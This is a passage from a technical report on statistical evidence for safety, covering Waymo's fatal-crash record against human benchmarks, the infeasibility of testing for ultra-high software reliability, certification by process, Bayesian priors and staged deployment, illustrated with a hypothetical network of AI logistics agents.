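Both crashes should count even though neither looks like Waymo's fault, because the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. To leave out blameless crashes fairly, we would have to leave them out of the human figure too, which would mean deciding who was at fault in thousands of crashes. Waymo itself counts all crashes regardless of fault. The drawback is that even a perfect driver would have a crash rate above zero. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo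 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

Counting only the vehicles that touch has a drawback as well, because it can leave out a vehicle that helped cause the crash. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong route onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it without touching it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This is about the closest thing on the road to an interaction failure, but Waymo leaves such crashes out of the standard comparison with human drivers because police data don't count vehicles that nothing touched. The company still has to report them to the regulator.

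RAND's benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It is the number of people killed per mile on all American roads and in all kinds of vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes on city streets. Counting vehicles instead of crashes can itself change the rate. If two identical cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles.

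The IIHS data provide a closer benchmark, though they stop in 2024 and leave out Atlanta. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, not counting freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, one would expect six fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these choices.

| Fatal crashes counted | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at RAND's rate of 1.09 | Chance of so few at the IIHS data's rate of 2.2 |
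|---|---|---|---|
| Two (all crashes) | 2.32 | 43% | 6% |
| None (only those that were Waymo's fault) | 1.10 | 5% | 0.3% |

The fairest entry is probably the 6% in the first row, because it counts both sides regardless of fault and uses the closer benchmark. It suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it just misses the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries. Both fatal crashes fit its definition of that category, so they may be two of the three serious crashes in its data. If so, deaths may have fallen by much less than 95%, but three crashes are too few to tell.

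A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, does not belong in this calculation because it happened after June and outside the five areas that make up the 271.3 million miles. Including it would mean including the Dallas miles too. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 miles per hour.

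### How well the forecast held up

RAND underestimated how fast a fleet could grow. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, over nine times as much as the 100 cars in RAND's forecast. RAND's best-known figures also assumed an improvement of only 20%, while Waymo's has been much larger. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. At that rate, RAND's formula requires 589 million miles to show a 20% improvement with 80% power. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would have an 86% chance of driving its first 14 million miles without any, which would be enough to show that it has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) quotes a peer-reviewed result from May 2025 that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles.

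But the successes are for fairly frequent harms, and RAND had said that injuries and crashes would be easier to assess than deaths. Its mileage figures for deaths still look far off. At its present pace, Waymo would need about 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles and over 50 to reach 11.3 billion. Getting the upper bound below 1.09 would take about another year and a half, for a total of 578 million miles, if there is no third fatal crash.

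RAND's main claim was about proving safety before release, and nothing since has contradicted it. Waymo collected these miles on public roads with no driver, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough. That decision had to rest on other evidence, such as simulations. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software, so not all of them were driven by the version now on the road.

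Waymo's record probably isn't typical of driverless cars in general either. Uber shut down its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman who had been thrown in front of it. A company has to avoid crashes like these to build up hundreds of millions of miles, so the company with the longest record is likely to have been unusually careful, unusually lucky or both.

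### Agents have no odometer

AI agents can accumulate exposure even faster than Waymo. Suppose agents in the invented logistics network double-book a berth once in every million deals. At a billion deals a day, the operators would need less than two and a half hours to collect the 96 cases required to estimate that rate to within 20%. Estimating the rate of nationwide lock-ups equally well would also require 96 lock-ups.

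Cars also have the advantage of a human benchmark. People disagree about how safe a driverless car should be, but they can at least compare its safety with a human driver's. Human freight clerks have never made a billion deals a day, so there is no human rate of lock-ups to put into RAND's formula. Somebody has to choose an acceptable rate instead, and defend it without a human record for comparison.

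Everyone accepts an odometer's figure for mileage, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless miles. The others have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. In China, Apollo Go, a large robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven over 118 million driverless miles, but the government does not publish crash data. For agents there isn't even an agreed unit, since one developer might count messages, another deals and a third hours of operation.

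Failures that involve several agents are also easy to count more than once. Cruise cars scraped each other twice in 2023, and Teoh and his colleagues want the federal database to give each crash a single identifier shared by every vehicle in it, whichever company runs them. Developers whose agents deal with one another would need the same system. Otherwise, a dozen developers could each log the same lock-up as a separate failure, or none might log it if each blamed another's agents.

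Even a perfect count of miles and crashes can mislead when the vehicles depend on one another. In early April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, and cars stopped across the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Adding up the fleet's miles treats each car as a separate trial, but these cars apparently stopped for a shared reason.

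## Why ultra-high software reliability cannot be shown by testing

At 25 miles per hour, the average speed of RAND's hypothetical fleet, the American death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. The target for airliner software is more than 200 times stricter. Ultra-high reliability means failure rates too low to check by feasible testing, typically below one failure per 10 million hours. The airliner target is within that range, and human driving is just outside it. In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers worked out why testing cannot confirm such rates for software, and engineers still disagree about what to do instead.

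### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Checking that total by adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service.

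A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a system that just meets this limit still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (This implies 100 million flight hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft.) Littlewood and Strigini thought the requirement reasonable because an aircraft has many such systems. If all hundred of the regulators' failure conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have ten catastrophes on average.

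Other industries have set similar targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention an air traffic control computer that was allowed at most three seconds of downtime a year, and a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

For hardware, engineers usually establish such low failure rates by multiplying the rates of individual parts, which are high enough to measure. If one part has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour and its back-up has a 1-in-10,000 chance, both fail in the same hour once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy shares those mistakes. A back-up running the same program will fail on the same input, and even separately written versions tend to fail together more often than independence would predict. Engineers therefore can't multiply the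 rates, and have to observe the whole system for long enough to show that its failure rate is that low.

### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long that would be for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. If testers run several copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies. The last column below applies the rule of three to the same system.

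| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure | Clean running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The airliner limit is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour, not per ten hours, so demonstrating it takes a tenth of these times. Even then, 10,000 copies would have to run for 34 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli noted that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Bayesian methods, which combine the test record with a prior, don't reduce the required time much unless the assessor is already nearly convinced that the system is reliable enough.

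The calculation also overstates the evidence from the larger tests, because it treats 10,000 copies running for a year as equivalent to one copy running for 10,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ten thousand copies started together would accumulate 350 million failure-free hours and then all fail on that same day.

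### Systems that can be tested faster than they run

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can feed inputs much faster than they arrive in service. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs the software has to handle correctly, and a slow system receives few of them, so a short test can cover a long period of operation. The expected time to a failure in testing is the number of inputs in a mission multiplied by the time each test takes, divided by the allowed chance of failure.

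Suppose a system receives one input a day, or 0.42 on average during a ten-hour mission. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure per mission then means one failure in about 420 million inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure is 1.3 years. The wait would be 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1,900 years for one input a minute, and only 16 days for one input a month.

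Butler and Finelli didn't expect this to help much with the systems they cared about. A flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, and testers can't change that rate. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. A person or program also has to check whether each answer was right.

Checking the answers can take far more computing time than running the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated tests of a control algorithm at Britain's defence research laboratory. The algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second on one processor core, but only 320 a second with the program that checked its answers. That was still fast enough for a 32-core machine to try, in less than a day, all 134 million possible inputs of a small program that takes three 8-bit numbers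 and three on-off flags. After such a test, no statistics are needed to say how the program responds to an input. Ashmore thought that many programs built into equipment were small enough for millions of tests, but that millions of hours of testing for software that runs continuously was barely plausible.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much faster computers now allow very extensive simulated testing. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

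Testing has worked well for more modest targets. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England acts only when something else has gone wrong, which may happen once a year or less, so testers can simulate centuries of demands on it. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) recounts that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that this was enough. The reactor also had a simpler, hard-wired backup protection system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met the one-in-1,000 target.

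The invented logistics network would be much harder to test than a reactor protection system. It makes over 11,000 deals a second, and a faster-than-life test would need realistic customers and weather, as well as working copies of every rival firm's agents, running faster than they do in service. A simulation 300 times faster than life could cover in one year the 300 failure-free years needed to support a limit of one failure per century. But the result would count only if the simulated years included the circumstances that cause lock-ups, and nobody knows what those are because nobody has yet seen a lock-up.

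### Predicting reliability from bug fixes

Most software fails many times during development, and after each failure programmers fix the fault and run the program again. If the intervals between failures get longer, a reliability growth model fits a trend to them and estimates how reliable the program is now and how reliable it will become. This method has the advantage of using the whole debugging record as evidence, not only the tests of the final version.

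Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a military-style command and control system that had 130 failures in testing. Littlewood's later paper gives the times in seconds, which this report converts to other units.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Running time divided by that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 hours | 4.8 minutes | 22 |
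| 70 | 4.5 hours | 7.3 minutes | 37 |
| 100 | 11.7 hours | 12.9 minutes | 54 |
| 130 | 20.7 hours | 17.6 minutes | 70 |

The program improved, but each improvement took longer than the one before. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. At that pace, every doubling of the mean time to failure requires nearly four times as much testing. Raising the mean from 18 minutes to a billion hours would take about 32 doublings.

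Littlewood and Strigini explain that some faults cause failures often and others very rarely, and testing tends to find the frequent ones first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood supports this with data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults in each product were so rare that a given fault would cause trouble only once in 5,000 years of running, while the most active faults caused trouble every 19 months.

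In the first of these products, the most active faults were 0.7% of the total, yet at Adams's rates they would have caused about 42% of the failures. The rarest third would have caused less than 1%. Debugging can therefore prevent many failures by removing a few faults, but it is likely to leave very rare faults in place, and these can still be very harmful.

Butler and Finelli examined what a reliability growth model would predict if its trend continued. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One, A1, failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage of debugging and on 0.08% at the sixth. In the fitted trend, removing each bug cut the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours allows fewer than three failures per million billion inputs. If the trend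 continued, A1 would reach that level after programmers had removed 23 bugs.

But testers would have to find the bugs first. The 23rd and last bug in program A1 would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The growth model therefore reduces the 1.14 million years of plain testing by a factor of about three for A1. Even that reduction depends on extending a line through six points across another eleven orders of magnitude. For a slow system that receives one input a minute and has a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the last bug in A1 would still take 42 years to find, even if testing ran a thousand times faster than normal operation.

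Growth models have another weakness at any level of reliability. Most assume that fixes work, or average out the ones that don't, but a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Earlier failures provide little evidence of whether the most recent fix did so. To be cautious, Littlewood treats a repaired program as new and counts only the failure-free operation since the last change. Under this rule, a developer who updates an agent every month never has more than a month of failure-free operation to count, however many years the agent has been in service.

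### Certifying the process instead

Regulators judge airliner software by how it was developed and do not ask for a measured failure rate. Under the industry standard, DO-178B (1992), and its revision, DO-178C (2011), developers must follow specified practices for requirements, design and checking, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The committee behind the standard looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors but found none it trusted enough. The FAA says it relies on the development process because the states of a complex system either cannot all be listed or are too many to test.

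In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini criticized this position, saying that a very low failure probability was required but, since nobody could prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They did not dispute that good practice helps, but objected that nobody had shown how much. Suppose a company has used the same process for ten products and all ten turned out ultra-reliable. With no other knowledge, the estimate 1/(*n* + 2) puts the chance that the next one falls short at 1 in 12. Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that somebody could tell that the first ten had met their targets.

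Some engineers who oppose this view reject failure probabilities for software altogether. They argue that software is deterministic, so it is either right or wrong, and that assigning it a probability only encourages self-deception. Other opponents accept the statistics and use them to defend the present system. They argue that if testing can't demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, the standard was right not to require it. Daniels and Tudor combine both arguments. They call the usual statistical model of software failure "fundamentally flawed" except in special cases, and they hold that careful development, backed by mathematical proof where possible, can show that software is safe before it enters service.

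In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini responded both to critics who reject probabilities and to defenders of the present system. They argued that the critics, who usually recommend better development practices, still rely on probabilities, because calling one set of practices better means that it leads to accidents less often. To the defenders, they replied that a calculation is useful even when it shows that the grounds for confidence are weak. A regulator can then refuse the system being assessed, accept it with limited confidence, or set a less strict target and openly defend it as a judgement about acceptable risk.

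Their argument is stronger, partly because leaving out the number doesn't stop people from using one. Ashmore gives an example in which an accident happens if a program and its mechanical back-up both fail, or if a third part fails. The back-up has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the third part 1 in 100,000. Analysts often enter an absurdly low rate for the program, such as 1 in 10³¹, which makes the third part look like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, the program and its back-up fail together ten times as often as the third part fails.

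Those who judge software by how it was developed are right that good practice counts as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that it bears on the chance that the software has no faults at all, rather than on how often faulty software fails. Littlewood gives an example of how to use such evidence. Suppose tests support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands for a complex protection system, and careful proof leaves a 1% chance that its simple back-up contains any fault. If a faulty back-up fails whenever the main system does, and a fault in the back-up is independent of the main system's failures, then the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Showing this by direct testing would take 100 times as many demands as testing the main system.

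How reliable software can be shown to be depends on the system, the evidence one can collect about it and how much testing somebody will pay for. Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a numerical limit, typically one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but in the retrospective they deny having set one. They call it "absurd" to claim the same limit for a reactor protection program, which may be a few lines of code with no operating system underneath, and for air traffic control, which involves huge networks of interacting programs. Interacting agents from many developers are closer to air traffic control.

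### But airliners did turn out to be reliable

The best evidence for certification by process is the later safety record of certified software. Daniels and Tudor report that 27,012 commercial jets were in service and that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software written to the standard failed to meet its requirements. If each jet flies about nine hours a day, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the fleet flies about 90 million hours a year. Thirty years at that rate would be 2.7 billion hours, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 losses per billion hours. The real bound is somewhat higher because the fleet used to be smaller, but it is still close to the target, and it covers all such software failures together.

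In their 2022 letter *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive. But they object that the evidence came from decades of passenger flights, whereas the regulator had to decide before any passengers boarded. A single type of aircraft also produces much less evidence than the whole industry. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew 100 million hours over its lifetime without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its catastrophe rate would still be 30 per billion hours, 30 times the limit.

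The industry's record could in principle support claims about the next type of aircraft, because the same process is used to develop it. Littlewood and Strigini say this would require showing that most systems really had reached one in a billion and that following the standard was the reason. One could then estimate the chance that the next system will reach it too. They expect that, on this evidence alone, the risk of a catastrophe during the new type's lifetime would still be too high, though testing and early operation could reduce it.

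Good records have also ended abruptly. Switches in the US Bell telephone network reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Littlewood notes that experienced engineers were right about recent airliners before they entered service, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

The airliner record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor stress that the requirements themselves are the weak point. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software followed its specification, which required it to push the nose fully down after a sensor failed. Such a count would also miss a lock-up in the invented logistics network, because every agent that refuses to give up its berth is following its instructions.

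## Prior knowledge and staged deployment

The calculations so far mostly assume that nobody knew anything about a new system before it ran. In practice, its developers know how they built and checked it, and how similar systems have behaved. If this knowledge counts as evidence, a shorter failure-free record might be enough. Engineers have also proposed using the record to predict only the next few months of operation, then expanding deployment if those months pass safely.

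### Updating a belief about a failure rate

In a Bayesian update, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possible failure rate λ by the chance of the observed record at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the rate is either one failure per 100 hours or one per 10,000, and the two seem equally likely. The chance of 500 hours without failure is 0.7% at the first rate and 95% at the second, so after such a run the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 0.7%.

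Real assessors have to consider a range of rates. Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution, a curve set by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the expected rate drops from *a*/*b* to *a*/(*b* + *t*₀).

Littlewood and Strigini represent an assessor with no earlier knowledge by treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. Setting *a* and *b* close to zero is an alternative, but when no failures have been observed, the result is not a valid probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini's prediction then takes three steps.

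1. After *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability density of λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀).
2. At any given λ, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is e^(−λ*t*).
3. Averaging this chance over all possible rates means integrating *t*₀e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*)) from λ = 0 upwards, which gives *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of lasting another 53. A 50% chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

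Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as much weight as a rate between zero and one. They therefore also consider an assessor with real prior beliefs, who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test in one of their solutions, and at 49.9% in another, so the test raises the assessor's estimate only slightly.

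With some other priors, a clean test would raise confidence more. The test only rules out failure during the test itself. Suppose someone initially gave the software a 50% chance of failing in the first 1,000 hours and a 25% chance of surviving those and a million more. After a clean 1,000-hour test, they would also give it even odds of surviving the next million. This prior makes sense if bad software fails quickly and the rest hardly ever fails, but the very rare faults in the IBM products are a reason not to assume that.

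### Priors from past cases

When there are no failures, the choice of prior strongly affects the result. Winkler and colleagues show this with the contrast agent that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. If all risks are considered equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 1.8%, almost exactly the figure from the rule of three. Another standard prior for people who claim no knowledge puts more weight near 0 and 1, which lowers the limit to about 1.1%. More extreme versions can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

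Winkler and colleagues recommend using actual knowledge instead. They imagine an assessor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients with no adverse event, the assessor expects a risk of 0.022% and is 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

That expected risk is only a seventh of the old agent's, even though a clean record this short would be likely if the two agents were equally risky. The estimate is this low because of the curve that Winkler and colleagues fitted to the assessor's two beliefs. The curve also implies a belief the assessor never stated, that before anyone received the agent, there was about a two-in-three chance that its risk was below one in a million.

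A prior for software could come from the record of the method used to develop it. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the estimate used for the company with ten ultra-reliable products gives it a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again. A 90% prior therefore requires eight successes without a failure, and a 99% prior requires 98. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They expect a failure-free test to increase the confidence such a record gives, but not dramatically.

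### Assuming the worst about everything else

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use prior knowledge without having to invent a full prior distribution. The assessor states one or two beliefs that they can defend. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand, out of all the priors that fit those beliefs.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) tested an argument they had heard from safety assessors: "I'm 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, so I can safely treat it as below 1 in 1,000." If *x* is the assessor's doubt and *y* is the claimed limit, the worst prior gives probability 1 − *x* to a failure rate of exactly *y*, and probability *x* to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the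 next demand is then *x* + *y* − *xy*. With 1% doubt, this is just over 1 in 100, about ten times the 1 in 1,000 that the assessor considered safe.

Assuming that a system always fails if the claim about it is wrong is too pessimistic for most purposes, but doubt about the claim still accounts for most of the risk under milder assumptions. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which a failure probability of one in a billion is claimed with 99% confidence, and the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand could then be about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. A stricter claim would not help unless confidence in it also rose.

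Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars and compared the results with RAND's. They imagined a developer aiming for a death rate ε that is one hundredth of the human rate *p*. Before road testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the cars have reached this goal, perhaps because a simple and well-checked safety system can stop the car.

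1. The worst prior puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, and the rest just above *p*.
2. Driving *n* miles without a death multiplies the odds that the cars are safe enough by e^(*n*(*p* − ε)).
3. A 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, so *n* = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(*p* − ε).

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
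|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. RAND's 275 million miles is almost the same as the result for a 50% prior, so prior knowledge reduces the miles needed only for someone who already thinks the cars are more likely than not to have reached the goal. A 90% prior is equivalent to odds of 9 to 1, which the 69 million miles only have to double. Those miles are weak evidence on their own, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering them without a death.

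With one death on record, the classical method in the comparison needs 243 million miles to support a death rate of 4.12 per billion miles, while the conservative method with a 90% prior needs 3.9 billion. This is because, once a death has occurred, the worst prior is one in which cars that have reached the goal are nearly perfect, with one death in a million billion miles. Such cars would almost certainly not have had a death yet, so the death is strong evidence that the cars have not reached the goal.

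That near-perfect rate comes from a floor that Zhao and colleagues set with rare hardware failures in mind. The floor looks far too low for a count that includes deaths other drivers cause, like the two in Waymo's record. Raising it to one death in 100 billion miles would cut the requirement from 3.9 billion miles to about 1.6 billion.

Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one question can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected number of deaths. Assessors can also reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that lack detail, even when they try to use them conservatively. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for logs that record when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger.

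### The chance that there is nothing to find

Some assessors express their prior as the probability that a system has no relevant fault, meaning no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that this probability is what certification by process provides. The standard for airliner software sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels they list. Inspectors don't expect to find faults when they check these objectives, but the additional objectives can increase confidence that there are none.

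If *P* is the probability that a system has no relevant fault and *q* is the chance that a faulty system fails on one flight, the chance of surviving *n* flights is *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ. This never falls below *P*, because only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. A system with a 99% chance of having no relevant fault therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing. Showing that the failure rate is below some small non-zero limit can't give this assurance, because even a tiny rate leads to failure eventually.

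Rushby and colleagues would estimate *P* by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault the objectives should have excluded. They would also count how many certified systems have run without such a failure. They acknowledge that experts can be overconfident and that a system may not have run for long enough to reveal its fault. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property of a program later turned out to be false, which is the figure one would need to derive a prior from a proof.

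### Predicting the next period

For an aircraft type, *n* could be 100 million flights or more, while flight tests provide about 1,000. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that when a type enters service, the regulator only needs confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record is evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. They call this a "bootstrap" and think it explains how aircraft certification works.

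The calculation uses a worst case from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). The assessor states only *P*, and the method assumes that a faulty system has whichever failure rate makes a failure in the next period most likely, given that none has happened yet. This rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon.

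Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) tabulate the results in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. If we apply their table to the invented logistics network, with a system-year as the unit, it shows how strong a prior we need for 99% confidence that the network will not lock up in the coming year.

| Clean years so far | Prior probability of no relevant fault needed |
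|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 25 | 53% |

Under Littlewood and Strigini's ignorance prior, it would take 99 clean years to be 99% sure that the next year will be clean. The rule of three requires 300 clean years to bring the upper bound down to one lock-up a century. Predicting a single year therefore takes far fewer clean years than establishing a low long-run rate, but only a good prior reduces the requirement to a few years. Both calculations assume that the network stays the same.

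A clean record supports confidence for less time when deployment is growing. In Bishop and colleagues' analysis, a 92% prior gives 95% confidence of no failure over five times as much further operation as the system has already had. A fixed fleet that has run without failure for two months can therefore run for another ten at that confidence. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one year without failure covers only about another year and a half. Software that spreads by copying can grow faster still, and if the agents' total operation doubled every month, the same confidence would last only 2.6 months, however long they had already run without failure.

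### An example with doubling

Suppose the logistics agents first run for a month in one region, cut off from all other regions, and no lock-up occurs. Each later stage adds as much operation as all the earlier ones combined, so the next three add one, two and four region-months, and the total after ten later stages is 1,024 region-months. The table gives the chance of at least one lock-up by the end of each stage, given what is known after the first month.

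| Stages completed | Total region-months | Chance of a lock-up, starting from ignorance | Highest chance with a 90% prior of no relevant fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 9.9% |

If operators start out knowing nothing about the failure rate and each stage doubles total exposure, every stage has a 50% chance of a failure. Operators who have passed nine stages know far more than when they started, but the next stage is as long as the first nine combined, so the chance is still 50%. Doubling exposure with only a clean record as evidence is therefore reckless if a failure would be serious.

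With the 90% prior, the highest chance of a lock-up in the next stage is 2.6%, again at every stage. The worst case is a faulty network that had a 49% chance of running without a lock-up until now, and a 24% chance of doing so from the start through the end of the next stage. The chance of a lock-up in that stage is therefore 0.1 × (0.487 − 0.237), divided by the chance of getting this far without one, 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487. The total chance over ten stages cannot exceed the original doubt of 10%, even though ten stages at 2.6% add up to 26%, because no single failure rate is the worst one at every stage.

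The result depends almost entirely on the prior probability that there is no relevant fault. If that probability were 50%, the highest chance of a lock-up in the next stage would be 17%, and at 99% it would be 0.25%. Expensive checking doesn't guarantee a high prior. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

### What could justify a strong prior for agents?

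The record of earlier networks can't yet support a high prior that a new network is free of the fault that causes lock-ups. Under the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula, a 90% prior would need eight comparable networks of agents, all known to be free of that fault. The invented network has no such predecessors, and a developer's record of building good agents doesn't count as a record of building good networks.

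The AI models inside the agents are also unlikely to be faultless. Bishop and colleagues don't expect the complex machine learning in self-driving cars for the general public to be faultless either, so they rely on a weaker belief, that the failure rate is probably below some small limit. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next period will pass without an accident. After one car drives for a month without an accident, three cars can drive for the next month and nine for the month after that. The nine can then run for another 4.3 months.

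This shortcut works only while the small limit itself adds almost no risk, which for these cars means roughly the first 100 vehicle-months. Agents would reach the equivalent point much sooner. At a billion deals a day, even a limit of one lock-up per trillion deals by itself allows a 1% risk within ten days.
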